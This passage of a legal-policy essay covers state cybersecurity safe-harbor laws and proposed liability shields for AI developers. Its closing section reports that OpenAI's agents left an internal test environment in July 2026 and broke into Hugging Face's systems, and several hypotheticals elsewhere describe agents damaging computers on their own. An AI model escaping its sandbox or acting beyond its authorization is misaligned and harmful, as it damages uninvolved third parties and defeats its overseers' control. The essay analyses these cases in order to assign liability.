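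In 2016, California's attorney general named 20 controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, as the minimum for reasonable security. The Sedona Conference criticized the list as cumbersome and static. A fixed list gives companies clearer notice than a cost-benefit test, but someone has to revise it as attack methods change.

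## State safe harbors for cybersecurity programs

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect on November 2, 2018, gives a company an affirmative defense against some data breach lawsuits if it has a written cybersecurity program based on a recognized framework. These frameworks are published sets of security practices that other organizations maintain, so the legislature did not have to write and revise its own list of controls. The act does not require companies to adopt a program. Several AI bills follow the same design.

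### How the Ohio act works

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* covers almost any organization that handles personal information. Its definition of a business includes banks, nonprofits and state universities, with no limit on size.

Suppose a staffing agency in Columbus with 60 employees keeps the names and Social Security numbers of 30,000 job applicants. Hackers steal the file, and the applicants sue for negligence. The agency has the burden of proving the defense, as the law firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018) pointed out when the act was new. It must show that:

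- it had a written program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as staff training, encryption and locked server rooms;
- it designed the program to keep the data confidential, and to guard against anticipated threats and against thefts likely to lead to fraud;
- the program's scale suited the company;
- the program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework;
- it complied with the program.

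Five factors determine the right scale for a program: the company's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of the data, the cost and availability of security tools, and the company's resources. Unlike the Article 4A factors, these mostly describe the company seeking protection, and only the sensitivity of the data directly reflects what victims could lose. A smaller program can still qualify if the agency is short of money, although identity theft would harm its applicants as much as a richer agency's. Ordinary negligence law generally does not adjust for a defendant's finances.

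Any company can choose from the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two of NIST's more detailed sets of controls, the federal government's security rules for cloud services, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) Controls and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. A company already subject to federal security rules for health, financial or government data can rely on those rules instead, but must comply with them in full. The payment card industry's standard counts only in combination with another framework.

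When a framework changes, the company has one year from the revision's publication date to conform to the revised version. For example, NIST published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2024, so an Ohio company relying on the framework had until February 2025. If a company combines several frameworks and two or more of them change, the year runs from the latest revision.

If the agency proves all of this, the applicants' negligence claim fails, even if the whole framework was out of date for the threat. The applicants could still argue that the program was too small, given the tools available at the time.

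The agency may find it hardest to prove that it complied with its own program. The act requires the program only to match a framework "reasonably", but it does not qualify the agency's duty to comply with the program in the same way. Suppose the program required security patches within 30 days, and the hackers used a flaw that the agency had left unpatched for 45 days. The agency could lose the defense, while a competitor that also took 45 days could keep it if its program allowed 60. Companies therefore have a reason to promise as little in the written program as the framework permits. Utah's later law reduces this problem by requiring only reasonable compliance.

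If the agency fails to prove the defense, the applicants must still prove negligence. But the defense has gaps even for a company that qualifies. Applicants could still sue for breach of a contract in which the agency had promised to protect their data. State safe harbors also leave regulators free to act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026). Ohio's defense applies only to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, so an applicant who sued in Indiana under Indiana law could avoid it. If the agency's program covers only "personal information", such as a name linked to a Social Security number, the agency has no defense when hackers take other identifying data that could be used for fraud.

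### Later state laws

Lawyers disagree about how many states have followed Ohio. In *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* (2025), the Center for Internet Security welcomed Texas's 2025 law, which recognized the organization's own controls. In April 2026, Crowell & Moring listed nine states, including Nevada, whose law dates from 2010. Nevada's law protects companies that take payment cards from damages if they follow the card industry's standard, unless they were grossly negligent or caused the breach deliberately. The National Law Review also counts Oregon. The table compares the laws that took effect after Ohio's.

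| State and start date | Who is covered | What is blocked | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2021 | Any person or organization | All damages under state law for inadequate security, and for a poor response or late notice if the program covered them | Written program based on a recognized framework and reasonably followed |
| Connecticut, October 2021 | Businesses that handle personal information | Punitive damages in tort suits | Written program based on a recognized framework; no gross negligence or willful misconduct |
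| Iowa, July 2023 | Businesses that handle personal information | All tort damages | Written program based on a recognized framework; yearly estimate of the probable loss from a breach |
| Tennessee, May 2024 | Private organizations, including nonprofits | Class actions | No gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas, September 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Punitive damages | Program based on a recognized framework and scaled to the number of employees |
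| Nebraska, September 2025 | Private organizations, including nonprofits | Class actions | No gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Oklahoma, January 2026 | Anyone who holds computerized personal information | Civil penalties, and liability in suits under the state's breach-notification act | "Reasonable safeguards" and proper notice of the breach |

Tennessee and Nebraska bar class actions over data breaches unless the company was at least grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in ordinary negligence. Companies there do not need a security program to get this protection. Each victim can still sue alone, but hardly any lawyer would take an individual case for a sum like the roughly $43 per person in UPMC's settlement. When a breach costs each victim little, the bar can protect a company almost as well as immunity. It may be weaker in federal court. In *Shady Grove* (2010),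 the Supreme Court let a federal class action proceed although New York law prohibited it, and victims in Tennessee could try the same argument.

Oklahoma's defense is nearly circular. A company qualifies for it by using "reasonable safeguards", and whether the safeguards were reasonable is what a victim would dispute in an ordinary lawsuit.

Texas limits its law to smaller companies and scales the requirements to their size. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), a business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simplified measures, such as password policies and staff training. A business with 20 to 99 employees must meet moderate requirements, including the most basic tier of the CIS Controls, and one with 100 to 249 must comply with a recognized framework. However, a separate clause requires every program to conform to a recognized framework. Read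 literally, that clause would remove the lighter requirements for the smallest businesses, and a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas law the weakest of its kind. Shook, which defends companies in breach suits, notes that punitive damages are rarely at stake in these cases and that small companies are less likely to be sued. It also expects the law to deter few lawsuits, because victims seldom know enough about a company's security before they sue to tell whether it qualifies for protection.

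### Florida's veto

Florida's legislature passed a much broader bill, HB 473, in 2024. It would have shielded cities and counties from liability for cybersecurity incidents if they substantially complied with the state's existing standards. Companies would have received the same protection if they followed the state's victim-notification rules and had a program that substantially matched current standards. Some failures to comply would also not have counted as evidence of negligence, according to the Florida Senate's *Cybersecurity Incident Liability* (2023).

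Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill in June 2024. In his veto message, reproduced in Radey's *Governor DeSantis Vetoes Cybersecurity Liability Protection Bill* (2024), he objected to broad protection for organizations that only substantially complied with minimum standards. He wrote that this "incentivizes doing the minimum when protecting consumer data" and could leave consumers with inadequate recourse after a breach. He invited the bill's supporters to work with the state's cybersecurity council on an alternative.

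The sponsor, Representative Mike Giallombardo, replied in Florida Trend's *Liability Protection* that full compliance "is nearly impossible" because the standards change often and it is hard to ensure that every employee completes the required monthly training. He saw the bill as an incentive for businesses to do more.

Giallombardo is right that a rule requiring perfection would protect almost nobody, since a large organization will nearly always have missed something. But the word "substantially" could excuse the one omission that let the hackers in. A revised bill could address both concerns by withholding protection only when the control a company skipped would probably have stopped the attack.

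The same year, West Virginia's governor, Jim Justice, vetoed a bill creating a similar affirmative defense, according to Troutman Pepper (2024). The bill would have required companies to assess the maximum probable loss from a breach and keep their security in proportion to it.

### Little evidence of any effect

Eight years after Ohio's act took effect, no court appears to have decided a breach case by applying its defense. Counsel Stack, a legal research service, links only two decisions, both from 2025, to its copy of the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*. Neither court evaluated a company's cybersecurity program, though the list may be incomplete.

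One lawsuit followed a cyberattack that exposed data CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services held on its clients' employees. Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal court in Ohio let the workers' negligence claim go forward. The ruling reveals little about the safe-harbor defense, because a company usually has to prove an affirmative defense with evidence later in the case.

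In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), people who played the Ohio Lottery's online games sued over a December 2023 breach that had potentially exposed their data. They argued that the defense in Ohio's safe harbor act implied a duty to secure that data. Judge David Cain of the Ohio Court of Claims rejected this, citing a clause under which the act creates no private right to sue. The ruling may not carry over to private companies, because the lottery is a state agency and the court held that it had no jurisdiction over the tort claims.

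There also seems to be no published study of whether Ohio companies adopted more frameworks, suffered fewer breaches or faced fewer lawsuits after 2018. The lack of evidence has several possible explanations. Most breach suits settle, so the defense could be reducing settlements without appearing in any court opinion. Companies may be reluctant to use it because proving compliance means giving the victims' lawyers detailed security records. Perhaps few companies that suffer a breach meet the conditions.

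A legislature that copies Ohio's safe harbor has no good evidence that the law prevents breaches or leaves victims worse off. A useful study would compare how quickly small companies adopted basic security controls after 2018 in Ohio and in a neighboring state without a safe harbor, such as Michigan. Insurers may have the data, since they ask applicants for cyber coverage about their security. The number of reported breaches would be a poor measure because companies with better monitoring discover more of them.

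### Paperwork and small companies

A company can write a policy for every heading in a framework and still run its systems badly. NIST's framework describes results to aim for but lets each organization set its own targets, and NIST does not certify anyone. Even outside assessment gives limited assurance. The retailer Target was certified as meeting the card industry's standard in September 2013, and hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it before the end of the year.

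This objection is weaker against the CIS Controls, which include specific measures such as keeping an inventory of devices and disabling unused accounts. Ohio also requires a company to write and follow its program, and Crowell & Moring warns that "paper" compliance will not earn protection. But a court can check compliance only after a breach, and only if the victims can pay experts to examine the company's records.

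Supporters reply that frameworks improve security at companies that would otherwise do very little. The sponsor's statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes small and medium-sized businesses as the most vulnerable targets because they lack money, staff and expertise. A ten-person shop whose employees all share one password would be safer if it adopted even Texas's simplified measures. The argument is weaker for Ohio's law, which gives the same defense to large companies that could afford to do much more than a framework requires.

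The floor argument also depends on small companies wanting the protection. If Shook is right that they are rarely sued and that punitive damages rarely matter, they gain almost nothing from paying for a program. Lower insurance premiums for companies with basic controls would probably influence them more.

### A federal safe harbor for software makers

State safe harbors protect companies that hold data, but the flaw that lets hackers in is often in software that another company wrote. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, released in March 2023, called for legislation that would make software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and set higher standards of care for software used in high-risk settings. A safe harbor would protect companies that developed and maintained their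 products securely. The strategy suggested basing the safe harbor's conditions on existing best practices, such as NIST's guide to secure software development, and updating them over time.

Ohio gave companies a defense without creating any new liability. The federal plan combined a defense with new liability because software makers usually disclaim most liability in their licenses and would otherwise have little need for a defense. The plan's limit on disclaimers resembles Article 4A's limit on account agreements.

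Congress never passed such a law. In June 2025, President Trump canceled a plan from Biden's last days in office to make federal software suppliers submit proof of their secure development practices.

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a narrower bill, for telecommunications companies, in September 2026, after Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine US carriers, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. A working group would write voluntary security practices and review them every two years, and independent assessors could certify companies that followed them. Under the U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), the group would include carriers, their suppliers and federal security agencies. The industry would therefore help write the standards for its own certification,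 although members could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit their employers.

The privacy group EPIC objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the bill would limit major technology companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in November 2026. Its future is in doubt because Democrats, who will control the committee from January, boycotted the meeting (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*).

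## Bills that would shelter AI developers

Since 2024, state and federal lawmakers have proposed protecting AI developers from liability if they take specified precautions. Some proposals would protect developers that follow a published risk framework, much as Ohio's cybersecurity act protects companies that follow a security framework and then suffer a breach. Others would protect developers that pass an outside inspection or publish safety documents. The table lists the measures that would affect lawsuits by people an AI system has harmed.

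| Measure | Condition | Protection | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Certification by a private body that the attorney general has approved | Affirmative defense in suits over injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct | Not enacted by May 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Verification by a licensed private body | Presumption against liability for injury or property damage | Listed kinds of misconduct, if they caused the harm | Not enacted by May 2026 |
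| Connecticut HB 5222 | Verification under a state pilot program | "Evidentiary support" in private suits | Not a shield | Legislature passed it in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published safety protocol and transparency report | Immunity for mass harm | Intent or recklessness | Back in the Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Public documents on how the system works and where it fails | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct, late updates | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |

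### Following a risk framework

Colorado and Texas both passed laws that protect AI developers who follow risk frameworks, but the protection applies only when the state's attorney general brings the case.

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required developers of systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. A developer that met the act's documentation duties would get a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care. A developer that had broken the act could still plead an affirmative defense if it found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise complied with a recognized framework, such as the latest version of NIST's AI risk framework together with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The act was due to take effect in February 2026,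 but legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026.

Texas's law, in force since January 1, 2026, mostly bans building or deploying AI with a harmful purpose, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. The law presumes that a company took reasonable care. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. It is also not liable merely because someone else used its system in a banned way.

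Neither law would help a developer against a victim's lawsuit. Colorado's legislators expressly excluded other legal claims from the presumption and the defense, and the Texas defense covers only actions by the attorney general. If a developer's agent damaged a stranger's computers, the owner could still sue for negligence, and the developer's compliance with the framework would be at most evidence of care.

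Both laws do reward a company for finding its own violations. The actual-knowledge rule in *Studco* had the opposite effect.

### Passing an outside check

A company that follows a framework assesses its own work unless someone sues. California's SB 813 would add review by private organizations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the attorney general would designate these "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. They would certify developers, audit their risk controls and withdraw approval from systems that fell short. The organizations' plans would have to address dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, models acting autonomously and the theft of models.

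A certified developer could then raise an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. That exception is narrow, because few AI companies are likely to harm people on purpose. A developer is more likely to release a model despite knowing of a serious danger, which is usually recklessness. According to Pillsbury's summary of the bill, that developer could still use the defense.

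SB 813 was before two Senate committees when Pillsbury described it, and California had not enacted it by May 2026. That month Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, counted Virginia and Connecticut as the only states to have advanced such verification through legislation.

Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that check whether AI systems keep particular risks to an acceptable level. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and propose measurable targets for each risk it wants to check. Verification would be voluntary for developers and for deployers that use other companies' models.

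Suppose a developer sells an agent that steers forklifts, and a licensed organization has verified it for collisions. A forklift crushes a visiting driver's foot. In an ordinary negligence suit, the driver could win by showing that a careful developer would probably have required a cheap sensor that stops the vehicle. Under HB 628, the court would start from a presumption against liability, because the verification was in force at the time and covered the risk that caused the injury. To overcome it, the driver would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one, that the developer had done one of the following and that this had caused the injury:

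- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- misled the organization to obtain its approval;
- broken a promise to the organization or a condition of its approval;
- failed to disclose new risks, known weaknesses or important changes to the system;
- failed to make a correction that the organization had prescribed.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so the driver would recover nothing if the developer had been open with the verifier and neither had thought of the sensor. The presumption is nominally rebuttable, but it gives a candid developer something close to immunity from negligence claims. The driver could not argue, as in *Hooper*, that the entire industry had lagged.

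The driver would also have to find out what the developer had told the verifier. Each verifier would publish an annual report, but the results would be mostly aggregated, and the verifier could redact trade secrets. The most useful documents would probably come out only during a lawsuit, after the driver had paid a lawyer to file it.

The bill's revocation rules are meant to keep verifiers strict. The attorney general must revoke a verifier's license if new technology has made its methods obsolete, or if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind verification was supposed to prevent. The attorney general may allow time to correct the problem if the public interest requires it. Read literally, the rules could put a verifier out of business after one serious accident, so verifiers would have good reason to be demanding, or to accept only the safest products. Revocation would not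 help the driver, though, since the presumption depends on whether the system was verified when the injury happened. The bill also doesn't require the verifier to pay the victim.

The bill had not passed by May 2026. It will lapse if lawmakers do not pass it before the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of 2026.

Virginia and Connecticut were more cautious. In April 2026 Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed SB 384 and HB 797, which direct a state commission to evaluate a framework for verification organizations, as Fathom (2026) reported. Earlier versions would have set up a licensing system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The final law orders only the study, so it gives developers no protection.

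Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot program in which the state's consumer protection department approves up to five verification organizations. A University of Connecticut institute will then recommend whether to make the program permanent. Companies that pass verification would gain what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. This suggests that a jury could count the verification in the company's favor. That would be the weakest form of safe harbor, and courts might well have admitted the evidence without the law.

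### Publishing documents

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give developers much stronger protection and would not require an outside check. It covers "frontier" models, those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or over $100 million of computing to train. The bill would protect their developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person had done it.

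To qualify, the developer must publish a safety protocol and a report on its test results, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol must summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it monitors models after release. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. The developer chooses its own thresholds and need only state "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could apparently qualify by stating that it will use none.

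The bill requires the developer to have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. A developer that promised to monitor its released model around the clock and then cut the monitoring team could therefore keep its immunity, unless a court found the cut reckless.

Greater harm could also reduce a developer's liability. Suppose a developer carelessly released an agent that broke into factory control systems by itself and destroyed $900 million of equipment. The owners could sue for negligence. If it destroyed $1.1 billion of equipment, they would recover nothing unless they proved intent or recklessness. But if a criminal had directed the $1.1 billion attack and used the model only as a tool, the shield probably wouldn't apply, because a person was meaningfully involved. Apart from weapons cases, the shield would protect a developer most when its own agent had acted alone.

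A developer can also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by letting a US federal agency test its models, if its protocol is similar to the one the bill describes. The drafting is careless, because such a developer is "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection, including the condition that it did not cause harm intentionally or recklessly. A court would probably apply the phrase only to the publication requirements, but the victims would have to argue for that reading.

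Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026. The Senate repeatedly extended the deadline for committee action, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and regularly summarize the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Outside audits aren't required until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

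The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate, would make AI developers immune from liability for their products' errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use the products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards as rigorously as competitors do. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any that users can't see. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction. It would also have to give professionals clear information about how the product fails.

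If a radiologist used an AI product that missed a patient's tumor, the patient could still sue the radiologist but not the developer, even if the developer could have foreseen the error. The developer's immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

The update rule is stricter. If the developer discovers on March 1 that its product often misses tumors in dense tissue, it has 30 days to update its documents. It keeps its immunity for a tumor missed on March 20. If it still hasn't published the weakness when the product misses another tumor on April 10, it loses the immunity, provided the missing warning caused the harm.

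The bill is easier to justify than SB 3444 because a trained professional stands between the product and the patient. The radiologist has a duty of care, can read the documentation and usually carries insurance. But the patient has no say in which product the radiologist uses. The radiologist also can't correct every error, since reading each scan as carefully as before would remove much of the product's benefit. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

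### The case for protection

OpenAI supported SB 3444 after previously focusing on opposing restrictive bills, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The company argued that the bill reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). OpenAI also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework.

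Supporters of these bills could also argue that jurors who know thousands of people have died may find it hard to judge fairly whether a developer's precautions looked sensible beforehand. One verdict could bankrupt a company that had been careful, and the fear of such a verdict could keep useful models off the market. A developer with a public protocol has at least committed itself to something that regulators, customers and journalists can check.

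The policy writer Dean Ball gives some support to this argument in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore losses too extreme to plan for. He suggests collective insurance for catastrophic risks, like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power. But his point also weakens the case for immunity, because if managers already ignore the possibility of a ruinous verdict, removing that possibility would do little to encourage innovation, while victims would lose their claim on the company's assets and insurance.

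For ordinary harms, Ball considers a compromise in which companies or a standards body would set industry best practices, and a company that met them would have an effective safe harbor. The practices would be optional, so a start-up with a better idea could use its own method and pay for any harm through insurance. A licensing system would be less flexible, because it would keep the start-up out of the market until a regulator approved its method. Ball worries that courts would gradually erode the protection, as they have eroded other limits on liability.

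He also thinks developers should want a compromise, because doing nothing is their riskiest option. Judges built much of modern product liability without legislation, so they could also extend it to AI.

The weak point is who would write the practices. If leading developers wrote them, they would set the conditions of their own protection, and Judge Learned Hand rejected common practice as a complete defense for a similar reason. An independent standards body would be better if it could revise its standards as quickly as models improve.

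Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so lawmakers should not fix one testing method in a statute. Under Fathom's proposal, government would set the safety goal, licensed verifiers would compete to find good ways of testing for it, and regulators could revoke the license of a verifier whose work failed in practice. Fathom compares this to financial auditing and product safety certification.

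Competition could also weaken the tests, because developers who choose their own verifier may favor a lenient one, at least until an accident exposes it. There may be too few verifiers to compete. Anthropic (2026) warns about "evaluator shopping" in its proposals for government and acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Ohio's bill requires rules on conflicts of interest but lets the company choose its verifier.

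### The case against protection

Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would require large developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. The company wrote that compliance with a federal regime should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also wants Congress to leave state common-law claims alone. A jury could presumably still treat compliance as evidence of care.

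Anthropic concedes that the discipline of evaluating and governing AI "is young". That is a good reason not to let compliance with a statute's requirements decide a lawsuit. If experts are still learning which tests predict dangerous behavior, a developer may pass every required test and still have missed an obvious precaution. The disadvantage is that careful developers get less legal certainty in return for their spending, so the statute's duties need enforcement. Anthropic proposes civil penalties that rise with global revenue and with repeated violations.

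Anthropic also opposed SB 3444. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make developers publish safety plans and hold them liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would also let members of the public report safety incidents to the attorney general. Both companies have commercial interests in this dispute, since the rules would apply to them.

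Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with lawmakers on stricter liability bills, called SB 3444 "pretty indefensible". He objects that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events by meeting a very weak requirement. The bill's text supports this objection, since a developer could qualify with a vague protocol and no outside assessment.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objects to the mental state that victims would have to prove under SB 3444. For highly dangerous activities, Lior says, the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter. The comparison holds only if courts treat AI development as such an activity, which they have not done and may never do. But the bill would still require much more of victims than ordinary negligence law, because they would need evidence of what a developer's managers knew instead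 of just proof that the developer was careless.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has written a model bill that takes the opposite approach. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, and would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had been careful. The threshold is nearly the same as in Illinois's SB 3444, which would excuse a careless developer. The model bill covers at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage, but also 500 serious injuries or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, and it adds up most harms over 12 months.

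The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost according to their contributions. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Businesses and users that only deployed the model would be exempt from this liability, though not from other laws.

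The bill also voids any contract that would make a deployer or other outsider reimburse the developer, and any user agreement that would limit victims' rights. Article 4A restricts account agreements for a similar reason.

Strict liability avoids a dispute about what "reasonable" meant at the time, but its effect depends on how much money the developer has. A company with $2 billion in assets that caused $50 billion of damage could pay only 4 percent of it. The company would also have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because it can lose no more than $2 billion. Insurance would help with both problems, but the bill doesn't require developers to carry it. The five-year rule could also discourage companies from publishing weights that researchers and small businesses find useful.

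A commenter on Ball's essay raised a further objection, which applies to any safe harbor based on agreement. Ball had proposed that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with generous terms for a florist and stricter ones for a hospital, and that participating developers receive a shield against tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for third parties. The commenter replied that a bystander has no contract with the developer, and someone must bear the loss. A careless developer is more to blame than the bystander and could have prevented the harm more easily.

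Ball's proposal would need lawmakers to set minimum compensation for bystanders, because the two parties to the contract have little reason to be generous to anyone else. Lawmakers, rather than the contracting parties, would then have to settle many of the difficult terms.

### Congress and the White House

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The request was about AI companies' liability in general. Republicans in Congress did not all agree. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, much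 as they can sue manufacturers (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to publish and follow plans to address catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A licensed verification organization would conduct the audits every six months, and fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

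The draft would block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not general laws. Ordinary negligence claims should therefore survive, as the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the clause implies. A state law based on the Future of Life Institute's bill would be more vulnerable because it singles out the development of frontier models. Courts often treat the threat of damages as a form of regulation, which would weaken the argument supporters could make that the law only compensates victims and leaves developers free to train whatever they like.

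Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act after receiving comments on the draft. It would license competing verifiers and judge both verifiers and developers by whether they adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Fathom welcomed the bill but wants it to give the government more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom's description mentions no protection from lawsuits. If the bill offers none, it is closer to Anthropic's position than to Ohio's. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

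Senators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

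Under this plan, a developer would have to justify its precautions before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit begins after the harm. If the secretary rejected a developer's evidence, a court would face the same difficulty as in *LabMD*, because "reasonable steps" is too vague to settle the dispute. If the bill defined the state laws it overrides to include negligence claims against developers, victims could lose their main route to compensation and get only federal oversight in return.

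Two proposals from the fall would make it easier to sue AI companies. Josh Hawley argued at a Senate hearing on September 30 that companies should be liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). His bill with Chris Murphy would add criminal liability to civil liability and would cover companies that operate agents as well as those that develop them (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

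A week later, Trahan released the other proposal, a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan to address catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Trahan has thus backed both a bipartisan audit system and easier lawsuits, which are compatible as long as passing an audit doesn't block a victim's claim.

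The White House has changed its approach to incidents. On October 9, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, adding that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Eastland reported. At a White House meeting on November 12, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit enforcement over cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. They argued that the old thresholds for taking action might be out of date and discouraged companies from sharing information. This account of the meeting comes from an anonymous official quoted in the Chinese financial site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

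A limit on penalties could well lead companies to report more incidents, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. It could also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents if a company can avoid a penalty by reporting its own carelessness. Agencies could reduce that risk by excluding reckless conduct and repeated failures from the limit.

The plan as reported applies only to federal regulators. It would not stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing, and a company's report might give either of them useful evidence. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits would therefore still have a reason not to report, unless Congress also restricted the use of these reports in court.

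## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion as a test of reasonable care

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Nobody appears to have sued OpenAI for negligence over this. The intrusion is still useful for working out what reasonable care requires of a developer, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its staff knew and when.

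### The intrusion and the warnings before it

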